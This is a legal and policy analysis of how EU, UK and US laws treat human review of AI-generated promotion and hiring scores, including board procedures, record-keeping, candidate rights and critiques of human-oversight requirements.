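Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment, promotion and university admissions as high-risk uses of AI. A promotion score stays in this category whatever the order of display, even if it is shown after a provisional rating. Article 6 exempts some systems that only prepare a decision or improve the result of work a person has already finished, but the exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work.

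Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a display order or a minimum override rate. Making people aware of automation bias may not improve their decisions, since Kupfer's participants checked more after a warning but did not make better choices.

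These requirements do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The regulation itself, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for enforcement. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

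Employers already have one lighter duty. The original Act required them to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, and the amended Act requires them to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also extends to employers a narrow permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company may need this permission to check whether its score or its board members' overrides disadvantage one group.

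The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An army's own model for its officer boards is probably excluded. A commercial tool that a defence ministry uses for both officers and civilian accountants is harder to classify, and the Act may well cover its use for the accountants. The Act can also apply to employers outside the EU if they use the scores inside it, and member states may give workers stronger protection.

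### When a human decision still counts as automated

EU employers must already comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under regulators' 2018 guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

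Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR has no blanket exclusion for armed forces, but it doesn't cover activities outside EU law, such as national security. How far it applies to a European officers' board may depend on the country.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

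The ruling fits an employer that buys scores from a vendor, but it is less clear how it applies to one that calculates its own. The Court also didn't specify what percentage counts as "strongly". Suppose the score gets a weight of 0.3 on average. It doesn't change the outcome for most candidates, but it may decide the outcome for one who is 0.2 points from the selection line. The judgment doesn't establish whether courts should look at the employer's usual practice or at that one candidate.

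In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make it easier to justify automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 did not change the GDPR, so employers need to track that proposal separately.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and its main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than the old law did, but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data. Employers must tell candidates about any solely automated decision and let them make representations, contest it and have a person intervene.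 The hiring manager in the ICO's example, who glances at candidates marked red before rejecting them, would struggle to show meaningful involvement in those rejections.

### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen people for hiring or promotion and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgment. A covered tool needs an independent bias audit every year, a published summary of the results, and notice to candidates at least ten business days before use.

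The result of the weight test depends heavily on how an employer groups its criteria. If the score counts for 30 percent, evaluations for 25, assignments for 25 and schooling for 20, the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer merges the last three into "file review, 70 percent", it no longer does, although nothing about the decision has changed. The rules concern the weight the employer assigns, but board members may rely on the score far more than that. An employer would be wise to apply the test to both the assigned weight and the weight measured in members' decisions.

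California has two sets of rules. Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 cover even tools that only facilitate a human employment decision, and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Separate privacy regulations, which affect larger private businesses, apply to automated employment decisions from 1 January 2027. They exempt decisions with enough human involvement, and define this more precisely than the other laws discussed here. A person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

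Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader, covering systems that assist an important decision and can change its outcome. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026 while it considered further changes. Employers there should confirm which text and date now apply before designing a procedure around the 2024 wording.

Human review offers employers little protection under US federal discrimination law. A selection procedure that disproportionately excludes one group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it, and a manager's approval doesn't remove the disparity. In *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues list equal-employment law as a constraint on AI hiring tools for the department's 770,000 civilian staff, whose legal position differs from that of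 uniformed members.

### One board under three arrangements

A hypothetical five-member board chooses 300 of 1,000 candidates with the help of a score predicting later performance. The table applies each jurisdiction's tests for human review as if the board sat there.

| Law | Score first, no reasons recorded | Score after provisional ratings | Screen before the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officer boards | Prediction may not be a permitted summary; members' own consideration is hard to show | Same doubt about the prediction; consideration is easier to show | Unlawful without a screening board and notice |
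| GDPR and UK law | At risk if results follow the score closely | Strongest position, if members do depart from the score | Probably an automated decision for those removed |
| California privacy rules | Depends on whether members analysed the rest of the file | Probably enough human involvement | Probably too little for those removed |
| New York City | Depends on the score's weight | Depends on the score's weight | Probably covered |
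| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

Suppose board members see the score first, and 290 of the 300 people they select are among the 300 highest scorers. Without independent ratings, the employer can't show whether members copied the score or reached the same conclusions themselves. The GDPR requires employers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, although failing to record reasons doesn't turn a human decision into an automated one. Reading times, training records and examples of members rejecting the score would help the employer demonstrate compliance. But if the records showed that members spent only 15 seconds on each low-scoring file, they would help a candidate challenge the decision.

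Suppose the log of provisional ratings shows that the board would have chosen 292 of the same 300 people without the score. That is good evidence that the organisation did not draw strongly on the score overall. The eight people who lost their places could still argue that it was decisive for them, a question the SCHUFA ruling leaves open. If members abandoned their own rating for the score nearly every time, the log could instead prove that the organisation did draw strongly on it.

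If software screens out 400 candidates and the board never sees them, the five members' careful reading of the other 600 files does not address a complaint from one of the 400. The test is whether someone with authority considered the individual file before the rejection became final. An official who scans a list of 400 names for obvious omissions has probably not done so. The GDPR can cover even a simple automatic rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required course, but New York's law may not, because it is aimed at statistical and machine-learning tools.

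For US officers, the Department of Defense instruction is much stricter. A service Secretary usually needs the Secretary of Defense's permission to narrow the pool, and may exclude an officer only if a separate screening board recommends it. The officer must first receive written notice of that board and the records it will consider, with time to comment. The board may use only general guidance, the records from the official file that were listed in the notice, and the officer's comments, so it couldn't base a recommendation on a score kept outside the file. These rules and section 615 cover officers, which helps explain why the screening pilot that Task & Purpose described began with enlisted boards.

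### What to record and who may read it

A useful record lets someone reconstruct what a member knew at each moment. It should contain:

- the model version, its input data and the exact score displayed
- the time at which each member opened the file and saw the score
- the provisional and final ratings, with a one-sentence reason if they were far from the score
- everyone whom a screen removed, and who reviewed the removal
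- the briefing that members received

A briefing that tells US officers how much weight to give a score is more than administrative information, so it falls under the rules on written guidance and should come from the Secretary. Staff also can't carry a score over from last year's board as a convenient summary. Unless the score has entered the official file, they have to submit it again under the same rules.

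How long employers must keep these records varies. The AI Act will require them to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, compared with California's four years.

Confidentiality rules limit who can use the record. Until members sign their report, a US officers' board may disclose its recommendations and proceedings only to members, recorders and support staff designated in writing. Afterwards the recommendations can go to officials who process them, but members may discuss the board's procedures only in general terms. Section 613a of title 10 also makes the deliberations, and any written record of them, immune from legal process. An officer who sues could therefore be unable to obtain the provisional ratings that would show whether the score changed the result. A service would also need legal authority to give those ratings to an outside researcher.

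Secrecy helps board members rate candidly, because a colonel who expects a general to read an unfavourable rating may not give one. However, the Secretary of a service must already have some randomly chosen board presidents, members, recorders and support staff interviewed each year to check that boards followed the rules. Interviewers could also ask when members saw the score and what they did when they disagreed with it, although the answers would be less reliable than a log.

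The Secretary also reviews each report for violations of law, regulation or guidelines under *10 USC 618*. If an audit finds that board members ignored the written rules on using a score, the Secretary can return the report to the board with an explanation. Removing names from the list is harder. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now be told if the President or the Secretary of Defense removes an officer for any reason other than misconduct.

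Board records are less secret in Europe. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. A board's ratings and notes about an applicant may therefore also be personal data, and the applicant can ask for a copy. Board members who know this may write bland reasons. Asking them for a page number and the fact they found there makes this harder, and also gives them less to fear from disclosure.

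### What candidates can learn and correct

Candidates may want to correct a wrong input, dispute a forecast or overturn the board's decision, and they need different procedures for each.

Wrong inputs are the easiest to fix. If the model missed a completed course, the candidate can produce the certificate and staff can recalculate the score. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and US officers are responsible for checking their own files. But an officer's letter is guaranteed consideration only if it arrives at least ten days before the board convenes, so if the service discloses the score a week before, the officer's response is not guaranteed consideration.

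Disputing a forecast is harder, because a 71 percent chance of qualifying for command can be correct even if the officer later fails to qualify. Candidates can do more with an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests. An explanation such as "your score would have been higher without the gap in evaluations in 2022" would be more useful than a formula, since the candidate might be able to explain the gap.

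The AI Act also gives candidates a right to an explanation of the system's role in an adverse decision, even if a person made that decision. It is uncertain whether candidates can use this right yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which would not include the right because it is in Article 86, in a later chapter. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed. An employer that can already give the explanation has little reason to wait for a court to settle this.

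A US officer who wants to overturn a selection board's decision may be able to get a special selection board if the first board acted unlawfully, made a material error or lacked material information. The special board compares the officer's record with a sample of records from the first board, including some it recommended and some it didn't. A wrong score might count as a material error, but the officer would have to know what the score was. The service would also have to decide whether the special board should see a corrected score, and whether the sampled records should keep the scores that the first board saw.

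### Does a required human signature help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and argued that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its model by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The experiments with recruiters support Green's first claim, since many participants followed wrong advice and overruled good advice.

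The signature can also shift blame to the board member who signs. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure in a system they barely control. A board member with two minutes per file and no access to the model's test results could easily end up in that position. Crosby and colleagues list legal accountability for personnel decisions made by AI as an unresolved question for organisations.

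One reason to keep the human review requirement is that reviewers catch some errors, as Army staff did when an algorithm left out military intelligence officers, though isolated mistakes are harder to notice. A better reason is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A candidate needs someone who can listen to a new fact and has the power to act on it, even if that person predicts careers no better than the model. Abolishing the requirement would remove that person and leave the weak model in place.

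The AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. It also sets requirements for a high-risk system's data, accuracy and risk management, but these are postponed until December 2027, as are the oversight requirements. Until then, an employer may be relying mostly on data protection law, under which a person's involvement can take a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions. Green's criticism is strongest here, because adding a reviewer reduces the employer's obligations whether or not the reviewer improves the decision.

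Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before deploying it. A selection board can produce that evidence with a trial on closed files containing planted errors. If members miss most of the errors that a careful reader could find, the organisation shouldn't present them as the safeguard against such errors. It could also require the official who approved the score to sign a separate statement of which tests the model passed and for which candidates it failed. Board members would then certify only how they had considered the files.
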